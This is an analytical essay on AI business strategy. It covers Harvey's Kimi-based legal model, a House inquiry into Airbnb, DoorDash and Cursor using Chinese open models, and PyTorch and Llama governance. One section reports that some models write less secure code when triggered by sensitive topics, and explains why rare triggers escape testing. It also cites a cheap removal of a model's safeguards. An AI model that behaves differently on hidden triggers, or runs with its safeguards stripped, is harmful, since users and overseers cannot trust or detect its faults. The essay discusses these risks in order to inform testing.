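The leaked margins imply that in June, on revenue of about $25 million, Harvey spent $29 million on models, or $2.20 per million tokens. An average price of $2.20 is believable for a company that mixes cheap and expensive models, so the margins are consistent with the public figures. Because token use grew faster than revenue after June, the cost per token had to fall by more than 43% for Harvey to break even in September.

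### Building Tenet

Harvey needed a base model that could work through long case files, and Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens at once. When Moonshot introduced K3 on the Kimi website in July, it conceded that the model trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Harvey trained K3 further with the hosting firm Fireworks. Harvey describes about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a short request from an imaginary law partner, a file of client documents and a marking scheme. The average scheme has 50 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a memo cites the right clause. Harvey used no customer data; lawyers on its staff and at outside firms invented the disputes and case files, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*.

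The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. K3 attempted each task eight times. A second model, the older Kimi K2.6, graded the results, and each attempt received a score relative to the other seven:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ spread of the group's rewards.

If the eight attempts averaged 0.60 with a spread of 0.10, an attempt that earned 0.75 would have an advantage of 1.5, and training would make the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt. The reward rose with the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect result. Harvey also favoured attempts that used fewer tokens for the same quality, since it would later pay for the tokens the model used.

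The training used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. At an assumed rental price of $6 per chip per hour, that would cost roughly $1.3 million, less than two days of Harvey's June spending on models. This excludes the lawyers, researchers and failed experiments, which could easily have cost more than the chips.

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July and Harvey launched Tenet in August, which left too little time for two months of training. Fireworks may have had the weights early, since Moonshot was already preparing the release with hosting firms, or Harvey may have included practice runs on other models in the two months. If Harvey relied on early access, it could have built Tenet through a private deal with Moonshot, without any public release.

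### Test results

Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, where a piece of work passes only if it meets every criterion. This is a severe standard. A model that met each of 50 criteria 97% of the time would pass only 22% of tasks if its errors were independent. Fireworks AI's *Post Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long Horizon Legal Work* gives these scores:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
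|---|---|---|
| LAB | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |

The LAB result is the most impressive, though Harvey wrote the benchmark and built its practice tasks on the same pattern. The gain on LAB Contracts is tiny. That score comes from 50 tasks, so two percentage points equal one extra task.

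Harvey had not trained Tenet on the last two tests, both of which outside companies wrote, but much of the gain on APEX Agents came from the harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools. Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness and compared the result with a K3 score from a different one. When Harvey ran the original K3 in its own harness, the score rose from 58.8% to 67.5%, so training added 6.5 points of the 15.2-point gain.

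A LAB task cost $5.62 with K3 and $5.92 with Tenet. Tenet passed more often, so the cost per passed task fell from $52 with K3 to $30 with Tenet, although a lawyer would still have to find out which tasks had passed. Training improved the model but didn't make each task cheaper, so any saving per task had to come from replacing closed models with K3.

### Hosting the model and choosing when to use it

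Few companies could run Tenet on their own machines. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI chips for K3, according to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*. Harvey trained Tenet on a platform that can also serve it to customers, so it avoids buying a cluster but has a bill that grows with use. The Next Web is therefore only partly right that owning a model turns a variable cost into a fixed one.

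Harvey's software sends each task to whichever model suits it, and Tenet became one more option. The company has also trained smaller models for narrower jobs, which could save much more money. One, built on Z.ai's GLM 5.2, pulls facts from up to 10,000 documents at a time into a table. In Harvey's tests, it gave better answers and citations than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost. Another, built on the small Qwen3.8-27B, learns a law firm's past work in advance so that it does not have to reread the files for every question. Harvey found that this cut the cost of a query by 90% and gave results competitive with those of leading models.

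Harvey still rents models for other work. On 23 September, a month after Tenet's launch, OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described how Harvey uses Astra, a closed model, to analyse material and draft documents. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors on a slide that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. Both companies want to keep Harvey as a customer, so the slide is weak evidence of how much of the work needs Opus. But Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra praised Astra in OpenAI's article, which he would have had little reason to do if Tenet could replace it.

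### Did Tenet restore the margin?

Tenet alone could have restored the margin only by taking over most of Harvey's work within weeks. In tests by Fireworks, which sells access to K3, K3 cost half as much per task as Claude Opus 5 on software engineering and about a fifth as much on command-line work. If savings on legal work were in that range, Harvey would have had to move 56% to 87% of its June model spending to Tenet to break even. But Harvey launched Tenet as a "research preview" and listed bringing its research into production as a next step.

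The other changes probably mattered a lot. Harvey could have sent easy tasks to cheaper models, including K3 without legal training, stopped its agents from rereading the same documents, or charged more. In July, Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) reported that Harvey was thought to be developing a new pricing model, and that Pereyra was open to law firms passing token costs on to their clients. Harvey's costs in June were $150 per $100 of revenue, so a 50% price rise would have brought it to break-even without a new model, if customers had accepted the increase and used the product as before.

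Gross margin also leaves out some of what Harvey now spends. Companies usually count model training as a research expense, which does not reduce gross margin, while fees for rented models do reduce it. A firm that replaces rented models with its own can therefore report a higher gross margin even if its total spending barely changes. Harvey plans to put much of the $550 million it raised in September into computing and model training. To judge whether Tenet paid for itself, an outsider would need to know Harvey's research spending and the share of tokens that Tenet handles.

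### What Harvey owes Moonshot

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights with a licence that lets Harvey use the model free of charge. Two conditions in the licence could still affect a company of Harvey's size.

If a product built on K3 earns more than $20 million a month, its owner must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently on the product's screen. Harvey earns $400 million a year, or about $33 million a month, so it is over that threshold unless it counts its services for litigation, contracts and so on as separate products.

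Kimi K3's licence requires a company to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if it sells "Model as a Service" and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months. The licence defines "Model as a Service" as giving customers meaningful control over a model's inputs, settings or training data. The Next Web raises the condition in connection with Harvey, whose revenue is far above the limit, but Harvey's main product appears to fall under the licence's exclusion for finished products that use a model inside particular features.

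Harvey's plans may require an agreement with Moonshot. Harvey (2026) said that its new funding would help law firms "build and own their intelligence", and its research aims include systems that those firms can use to build specialised models. A service that lets a law firm fine-tune a model on its own files comes close to Moonshot's definition. If it met that definition, Harvey would need the agreement before using K3 commercially at all, even if the law firms' models were built on Qwen.

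Neither condition applies to companies that get K3 through one of Moonshot's certified hosting partners. If Fireworks is one, Harvey may owe nothing. But the exemption mentions only "the Software", while the two conditions also cover models derived from it, so the exemption may not cover Harvey's model. Moonshot can still earn money from Harvey indirectly, through a share of what Harvey pays for hosting. It has sought a share of revenue from large American cloud companies and has reportedly signed such deals with smaller ones, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue Sharing Deals with US Tech Giants*.

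Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that these terms are stricter than those for Kimi K2 a year earlier, which only required displaying the name. He also found that most of the seven companies offering K3 on OpenRouter at its release charged the same as Moonshot. Revenue-sharing deals would help explain why they did not charge less. A firm that builds on open weights to escape a closed developer's prices may find less competition among hosts than it expected.

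### Which firms gain from a model of their own

The time a firm needs to recover the cost of adapting a model is

months = cost of the project ÷ (monthly model bill × share of work moved × saving on that work).

If the project costs $10 million and the new model does half the work at half the price, Harvey would recover the money in about six weeks, given its monthly bill of $29 million. The claims company, which spends $12,000 a month on Claude Fable 5.2, would need 278 years. To recover the money within six months, a firm would need a monthly bill of about $6.7 million, or $330,000 if it trained a small model for $500,000 instead.

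To benefit from its own model, a firm needs a high volume of work that is repetitive enough for one model to learn and easy enough to check. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, fits this description and sends 80% of queries through its own models, according to Constantin. The remaining fifth may include the hardest and most expensive queries, so Decagon's savings could be well below 80%. Abridge, whose software writes up medical appointments, is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights. Its work is also narrow and frequent, but mistakes are more dangerous and testing should cost more. Ramp, whose customers use it to manage company spending, is only considering training a model. "It made absolutely no sense a year ago," its co-chief executive Karim Atiyeh said, but he now thinks the case is getting stronger.

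Many firms can get much of the saving without training their own model. AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% by moving work from closed models to open ones, with a 2% drop in measured quality, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The same cut would have reduced Harvey's model costs from $115 to $51 per $100 of revenue at June's level of use. AT&T's programmers still use leading models to write code, but use open ones for simpler jobs, such as summarising it. A firm in AT&T's position should train its own model only if the extra quality or savings justify the cost of training.

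An adapted model can also lose its advantage quickly. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reports that in 2025 several general models beat Harvey's original legal system on particular tasks in the company's own tests, and that Harvey turned to adapting models from several developers instead of building its own. Moonshot surpassed Tenet's base within three months by launching Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was better and cheaper. Harvey can reuse its 1,750 tasks and their marking schemes on a newer base, but it would have to pay for the training and testing again.

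## Dependence on Chinese open models at Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash

Harvey can rebuild its legal model on a newer Kimi only if Moonshot keeps publishing weights and their use stays legal for Harvey under American law. In 2026 the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating this kind of dependence at the short-term rental platform Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They published their findings on 20 November in a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*.

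The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) opened the inquiry in April by stating that the two companies' use of Chinese models threatened critical infrastructure. Because the committees had a firm view from the start, the companies' own answers in documents, briefings and written responses are better evidence of dependence than the committees' conclusions.

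### What Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If each exchange, case and call used 3,000 tokens, Airbnb would process about a billion tokens a day through Qwen, nearly as many as the forty-person claims company uses in a month. Airbnb has said that the vast majority of its AI activity relies on American models.

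According to IANS, DoorDash told the committees that its staff had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 Chinese model families (groups of related models, such as Qwen) into use, each costing at least $5,000 to run. The claims company, which rents Kimi for $3,000 a month, would pass that threshold in its second month. All 25 together could have cost DoorDash as little as $125,000, so the number of families shows how widely DoorDash experiments but not how much of its work relies on Chinese models.

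DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, and said it could move most of its other uses off Chinese models almost immediately. The six-month figure is more believable, because a company under investigation for depending on Chinese models has a reason to say it could switch easily. But DoorDash might also have exaggerated that figure to discourage Congress from imposing a quick ban.

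DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang had already described one of the company's uses on X on 6 July, writing that its AI code reviewer sent simpler work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to the closed Claude Fable 5. According to ComplexDiscovery, DoorDash's tests found that this pair did better than the Anthropic models it had been using and cost less. The committees wrote to DoorDash's chief executive 25 days after the post. Quartz (2026) quotes a DoorDash spokesperson welcoming a discussion of how the company uses both American frontier models and open-weight ones. Other firms may have concluded it is safer not to describe their savings in public, which would make adoption even harder to measure.

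Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. They paid for computing instead, so figures for spending on AI developers would not reflect their use of Chinese models.

### Cursor builds on Kimi and then plans to leave

Anysphere launched Composer 2, its own model for writing software, on 19 March 2026. The model cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.7, up from 47.9 for its predecessor. Anysphere credited the improvement to its own additional training and did not mention in the launch post that Composer 2 had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

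Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 in Composer 2 became public when an outside developer spotted a revealing model name and posted it on X. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user asked whether the claim was true and why Cursor had not displayed Kimi's name. The Kimi K2.5 licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that it had been "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Cursor may not have broken the licence, since a private agreement with Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could have waived the condition.

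Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published by 26 March, describes two phases of training. Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns by predicting text) on data weighted towards code. It then used reinforcement learning, as Harvey did, on tasks that closely imitated real work in Cursor. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that improvements in the first phase carried over into better results after the second. This suggests that the quality of the base model still matters after a lot of further training, so Cursor could not switch to a weaker base without some loss of performance.

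Cursor started from Kimi K2.5's weights again for the next version, Composer 2.5. It placed third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and cost the same as Composer 2, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor now had a strong, cheap model to offer alongside the ones it paid OpenAI and others to use.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August in a deal that valued the company at $60 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). The cut-off date is 12 November (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI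 acquisition*).

Anysphere also told the House committees about its plans for Kimi. In the committees' words, it "plans to explore phasing out PRC-developed open-weight models because of geopolitical risk". Constantin points out that this plan includes no decision or timetable.

If Cursor did leave Kimi, it would have lost access to OpenAI's models and given up its Chinese base model within a short period. It would then rely more on its remaining suppliers and on SpaceX, which develops its own models. Cursor could also train a base model from scratch, which would end its dependence on other developers' weights but cost far more than adapting Kimi did.

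### What the committees infer

The chairmen conclude that American companies are repeating the country's experience with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think Chinese models could be harder to remove, because a firm can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into products whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

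Composer 2 supports the point about tracing, since Cursor's customers used a model built on a Chinese one without knowing it. DoorDash's answers fit the comparison less well. The company could list its Chinese model families, and it estimated that it could replace even the most deeply embedded one in six months. Removing Chinese models would be slow and expensive mainly for firms that don't know which models they are running.

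The committees also argue that Beijing wants this dependence. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Both are reasonable evidence of intent, but they don't show that the plan is working. The committees say that Chinese developers have started to make money from their foreign users. The stricter licence for Kimi K3 is consistent with this, but Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing.

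Some of the report's figures measure popularity more than dependence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models, but a download could be for a brief test or for a service that handles 80,000 customer conversations a day. The committees also reported that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. This ranking matters more than the download figure because a firm that has to stop using Qwen or Kimi needs a replacement. The American options improved the following month, when Amazon released Ergo, a near rival to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

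The committees also raise a concern that has little to do with the three companies. They cite an assessment that the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and an estimate that someone could remove most of its safeguards for $4,400. This is a serious danger, but criminals could still download the model even if the three companies stopped using Chinese models.

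Airbnb runs Qwen in the United States, which even the committees accept substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to cut costs. That is too harsh on Airbnb at least.

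### The copy a firm already runs

Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's current copy of Qwen, raise its price or change how it behaves. China's armed forces also seem to value this independence from the developer. According to IANS, the committees found a Chinese military project that called for running models from four developers on a network with no internet connection.

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, from 28 August to 12 November. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its own embedded models would take six months. A firm that needed that long would have no working replacement for about three and a half months after the notice period ended. Replacing a downloaded model would take just as much work, but the firm could keep running the old copy until the new one was ready.

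OpenAI's decision was unusual because it came after a rival bought one of its customers. Most customers of closed models face a milder problem, which is that the developer retires an old version and offers a newer one. A firm that rents an open model from a host has less protection than Airbnb, because the host could drop the model. The firm could then move to another host, but many open models have only one.

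### Future versions

A downloaded copy loses value as newer models appear. At the yearly price falls that Zhang and colleagues measured, 71% for a given level of capability but only 14% for models already on sale, a firm that kept its old model for a year would end up paying about three times the going rate:

(1 − 0.14) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.86 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 3.0.

The firm therefore has good reason to want its developer's next release, but the developer may stop publishing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark, or attach stricter terms. Beijing could also intervene. It has been looking at restricting overseas access to China's leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

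DoorDash has used models from at least six Chinese developers, which would help if one of them stopped publishing its models. It would help much less if the Chinese government restricted all of them. To protect itself against that, DoorDash would also need to test American or European models.

A firm that rents a closed model depends on future versions just as much, but the developer has a stronger reason to supply them. OpenAI earns money when customers move to its next model, while Alibaba earned nothing from Airbnb. But the developer of a closed model can refuse to serve a particular customer, whereas Alibaba can't easily withhold the next open Qwen model from Airbnb alone.

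### Permission to use the model

The licence and the law must also permit a firm to use the copy it holds. Licences vary a lot. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, while Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Stricter terms on a new release do not usually affect copies of an older one, so Cursor could keep using Kimi K2.5 under its original terms, regardless of K3's licence.

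American law is the bigger uncertainty. Congress could ban a Chinese model from some or all uses, and a firm would then have to stop running a copy that still worked perfectly. The harm would depend on how much warning the firm had. Suppose it needs six months to replace its model and starts on the day it hears the news:

| Event | Old model keeps running for | Time without a model |
|---|---|---|
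| Developer of a rented model gives 76 days' notice | 2.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Developer of a downloaded model stops publishing | As long as the firm likes | None |
| Government bans the downloaded model in 30 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| Government bans it in a year | 12 months | None |

A sudden ban on Chinese models would be worse than OpenAI's treatment of Cursor. This risk is also the one most clearly tied to the model being Chinese, since a firm running Ergo would have little reason to fear a ban. Firms that rent closed American models face less of this political risk, but they need the developer's continuing permission, which Cursor lost because of who bought the company.

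A firm's customers can also impose their own conditions. Cursor's customers write software with Composer, and some of them may have rules against Chinese technology. Those customers could not have applied such rules to Composer 2 until they knew which model it was built on.

### Behaviour that tests may miss

The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests don't reveal. They cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A standard programming benchmark would probably miss this, because its problems don't mention such subjects.

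Rare faults are hard to find by testing at random. Suppose certain words cause a model to misbehave, and they appear in one request in 10,000. The chance that a test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests includes even one of them is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%.

Of the 80,000 exchanges Airbnb's assistant handles each day, about eight would trigger the fault. Further training on ordinary support conversations might not remove the fault, because few of those conversations would contain the words that cause it.

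How much insecure code or political bias matters depends on what a company uses the model for. Insecure code is a direct problem for Cursor, whose customers may put Composer's code into their own products, and for DoorDash if its code reviewer overlooks a flaw. It matters little for Airbnb's summaries of support calls, and political bias would have few chances to appear in them. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny reports that the committees found such a fault in the models the three companies run. Some of the differences researchers found could be accidental results of training, but they would still be harmful.

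The same reasoning applies to a closed model, and in some ways a firm that uses one is worse off. It can't examine the weights, and the developer may update the model after the firm has tested it. A downloaded copy stays the same, so old test results remain valid and outside researchers can study the identical model. But the developer of a closed model can correct a fault for all its customers at once, while Airbnb would have to learn of a fault in Qwen and fix its own copies. An American developer is also easier to sue than a Chinese one, and has no obligations to Beijing.

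### The open-weights letter

On 24 July, three months into the inquiry, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), published an open letter to policymakers titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights reduce lock-in because customers can keep their data, adapt the model and run it wherever they like. They add that customers want to know they won't lose the knowledge they build up over time.

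The facts about Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor support much of this. Cursor built two versions of Composer on one set of Kimi weights, and it owns the results of that training in a way that it doesn't own its experience with OpenAI's models. DoorDash could combine an open model with a closed one, and says it could replace most of its Chinese models at once.

But open weights reduce dependence on a supplier more than they reduce dependence on a particular model. Cursor's extra training changed Kimi's weights, so if Cursor moved to another base model, it could reuse its data and methods but would have to repeat both phases of training and test the result. The letter's only answer for a firm whose government bans its model is a request that the government not restrict open models prematurely.

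The letter's signatories never mention China. They defend open weights in general and want the United States to lead in building them, so the letter does little to defend Airbnb's decision to use Qwen. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes the letter as a warning that restrictions could push more users towards Chinese systems. That would happen if Washington restricted American open models and left Chinese ones available. The signatories also concede that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. The House chairmen made a similar point about tracing.

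Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Fireworks and Together AI sell access to them. DoorDash, SpaceX and OpenAI also signed. By the end of August, OpenAI had given Cursor a good reason to worry about lock-in.

### What Congress and the administration have done

As of late November 2026, the federal government had complained about Chinese models much more than it had restricted private companies' use of them. Several agencies had barred Chinese AI services such as DeepSeek from their own work. Bot Mutiny reviewed the first 20 pages of the House report and found no allegation there that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken a law.

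In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The memorandum also described legitimate distillation as important to the industry. On 2 June, an executive order called for a voluntary process to evaluate the most advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes, the order states that this provision does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Neither document stopped companies such as Airbnb from running Qwen.

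If the US government punished Chinese developers for the alleged copying, the penalties might still extend to companies that use their models. Zhipu is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts what American companies may export to Zhipu and doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

Congress has considered narrower measures. A bipartisan bill described in AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* would identify AI systems from foreign adversaries and ban them from government use, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. The House committees were still recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal systems in November 2026, which suggests that Congress had not enacted one. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require annual reports to Congress on China's AI capabilities but would not itself restrict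 anyone.

The House committees had acknowledged in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that companies may choose Chinese models for their low cost, good performance and flexibility. Accordingly, several of the 12 recommendations in their November report aim to give companies an alternative or better information. These include a national effort to build American open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product for its buyers. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi on the day Composer 2 launched.

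The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and out of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Airbnb's support assistant would probably be unaffected. Cursor is more exposed, because SpaceX is a large federal contractor and would not want engineers on a government project using a tool built on Kimi. That may be part of the "geopolitical risk" Anysphere had in mind when it told the committees it might leave.

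## Control over PyTorch and Llama after release

Any firm that builds on someone else's open technology depends partly on what the owner does next. In September 2022, Meta handed PyTorch, its open-source toolkit for building and running AI models, to a foundation that other companies help govern. It kept control of Llama's licence and future versions, however, and in April 2026 it moved on to a new model whose weights it did not publish.

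### What Meta gave up in PyTorch

Programmers use PyTorch to define, train and run neural networks on different kinds of chip. Meta released it in 2017 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) reports that almost 70% of machine-learning papers with public code use it. Until 2022 Meta alone decided how PyTorch developed, and it could have dropped support for a particular company's chips.

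The PyTorch Foundation, run by the non-profit Linux Foundation, then took over PyTorch. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Meta on its first board, whose members vote on high-level business and technical strategy. Meta kept more control than this arrangement suggests. The same engineers continued to lead the technical work, and as late as July 2024 only Meta employees could give final approval to changes, because Meta runs its own systems on the newest version of the code.

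The PyTorch handover in September 2022 is unusually useful to economists because it changed who controlled the software but left the licence the same. Most releases change at once who may use a technology and who controls it. Every firm could use PyTorch free of charge before and after the handover, so a change in firms' behaviour is more likely to come from the change in control.

### Who contributed more after the handover

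Yue and Nagle collected the code changes that 4,138 people made to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023, and used email addresses and online profiles to identify their employers. A few companies heard about the plan early, so the study treats April to September 2022 as a transition period. In simplified form, the main equation is

active this month = a + b × chip maker × after handover + contributor effect + month effect + error.

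"Active" is 1 if a person changed any code that month and 0 otherwise. The contributor effect accounts for some people always being busier than others, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects everyone at once.

The handover affected everyone who worked on PyTorch, so Yue and Nagle had no untouched group to compare with. They instead compared chip makers' engineers with people who had no known company, and with employees of other outside firms, such as application developers and cloud companies. They also brought in TensorFlow, a rival toolkit that Google continued to control. Multiplying their estimates by the size of each group gives the number of people active in an average month:

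| | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 170 | 222 | 174 |
| Chip makers | 26 | 48 | 53 |
| Other outside companies | 36 | 37 | 32 |
| No known company | 78 | 92 | 95 |

Chip makers' activity doubled, while other companies' activity fell slightly. Yue and Nagle report the chip makers' rise as only 47.1%, mainly because they divide by the later level of activity instead of the earlier one. They also report a statistically insignificant rise of 25.7% for all outside companies combined.

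The chance that a chip maker's engineer contributed to PyTorch in a given month rose more than in every comparison group. The increase was 9.4 percentage points larger than for people with no known company and 11.5 points larger than for employees of other outside firms. ChatGPT launched two months after the handover and gave chip makers a new reason to invest in AI software. Comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow helps to separate the two effects. If ChatGPT explained the rise, chip makers should also have pulled ahead of other firms on TensorFlow. They barely did, and the gap between chip makers and other firms widened by 9.8 points more on PyTorch than on TensorFlow.

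However, PyTorch was also winning its competition with TensorFlow, which gave chip makers that could support only one toolkit a growing reason to choose PyTorch. Yue and Nagle answer that very few individuals moved between the two projects, but a company can switch by hiring new engineers for PyTorch and letting its TensorFlow work lapse. Some chip makers had also started to catch up under Meta. AMD's chips gained official support in March 2021, eighteen months before the handover.

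Meta's activity fell by about a fifth from its peak in the transition period, back to roughly its earlier average. Yue and Nagle argue that a firm with less control has less reason to invest. But Meta chose when to reduce its control, and may have invited other companies in because it already planned to do less. The number of active contributors rose by about 14%, and more than a third of the increase came from people with no known company, most of whom contribute once and leave.

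Nagle's research lab receives money from the Linux Foundation, which gained control of PyTorch. The findings aren't very favorable to the foundation, since they suggest that the handover helped the project as a whole far less than advertised.

### Why chip makers responded and other firms did not

The problem Yue and Nagle have in mind is what economists call hold-up. A firm spends money on something that is valuable only alongside another firm's technology, and the owner of that technology can later take the benefit away. A firm that expects this invests less or not at all.

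Suppose a chip maker must spend $5 million to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and would earn $8 million from extra sales if PyTorch kept supporting them. If the chip maker thinks there is a 50% chance that Meta will drop the support, it expects to earn 0.5 × $8 million = $4 million, which is less than the cost. If a shared board reduces that chance to 10%, it expects to earn $7.2 million, so it goes ahead.

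An application firm faces much less risk than a chip maker. If it spends $50,000 fixing a fault in PyTorch and then falls out with Meta, the licence guarantees that it can keep using its corrected copy. It also depends on PyTorch's general commands, which rarely change much, whereas a chip maker depends on code written specifically for its chips. Yue and Nagle therefore predicted that chip makers would respond more strongly than firms that only use PyTorch.

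Nvidia was the only chip maker to contribute less after the handover. Meta's control had posed little risk to Nvidia, whose chips were the first to get full support in PyTorch and were so popular that Meta could hardly have dropped them. Yue and Nagle also suggest that Nvidia lost influence once its competitors had a say.

Most of the growth in contributions came from chip makers outside the first board. Microsoft and Amazon had seats from the start and did not increase their contributions, so having a seat does not explain who contributed more. The hold-up explanation still fits if the chip makers contributed more because Meta could no longer act alone. But a smaller chip maker now had to trust a board that included Nvidia and AMD, and it is a little surprising that this worried it less than Meta had.

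Yue and Nagle also checked whether outside firms were picking up work that Meta had abandoned. They divided the code into 158 areas and found that outside companies tended to add more where Meta's own contributions had held up best. The change in control is therefore a better explanation than firms replacing Meta's work, though PyTorch's growing popularity could also explain the pattern.

### Why a model is harder to share than a toolkit

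Intel and Google can each add code to PyTorch for their own chips, and every user gets both additions. A model's weights are produced together in training, and there is no equally routine way to combine a law firm's fine-tuned Llama with a hospital's. Thousands of developers adapted Llama, but their work was not combined into the next version.

A foundation could have guaranteed Llama's licence terms, but somebody would still have had to pay to train a successor. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model cost an estimated $170 million. Split equally among thirteen companies, the size of PyTorch's board at the end of 2023, that would be about $13 million each, which Nvidia or Microsoft could easily afford. But the companies might not want to pay, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell access to models that a free Llama would compete with, and companies that paid nothing could use the result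 too. The funders would also have to pay again for each new generation.

The study also barely covers how application firms would respond if a model's developer gave up control. These firms had little to fear from Meta's control of PyTorch because they could repair their own copies. A firm that builds on Llama can't train the next version by itself, so in that respect it is more exposed to Meta's control than a PyTorch user is. Chip makers worried about Meta's control of PyTorch could at least send engineers to work on the toolkit.

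Some firms that only use PyTorch now support it formally. Shopify, which sells software to online shops, joined the PyTorch Foundation as a platinum member in July 2026, but membership does not show whether its engineers contribute code.

### Llama's licence

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 is generous to most firms. A company that distributes copies must include a notice crediting Meta, and every user must follow the law and Meta's acceptable-use policy. A company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before the release must request a separate licence, but a company that passes that number later does not have to. This condition mainly affects a handful of Meta's largest rivals.

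According to the copy of Llama 4's terms in ScanCode LicenseDB, Meta granted companies based in the European Union no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. An ordinary French software company therefore could not build a product on them. Its French customers could still use an American competitor's product built on them, because the restriction exempts end users.

### Meta's change of policy

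Meta gave some warning before it closed its models. By August 2025 it had delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama model, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind a paywall, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Meta cited new safety concerns. The commentary, which favours open release, describes a pattern in which companies publish models somewhat behind the leading edge and keep their best ones closed.

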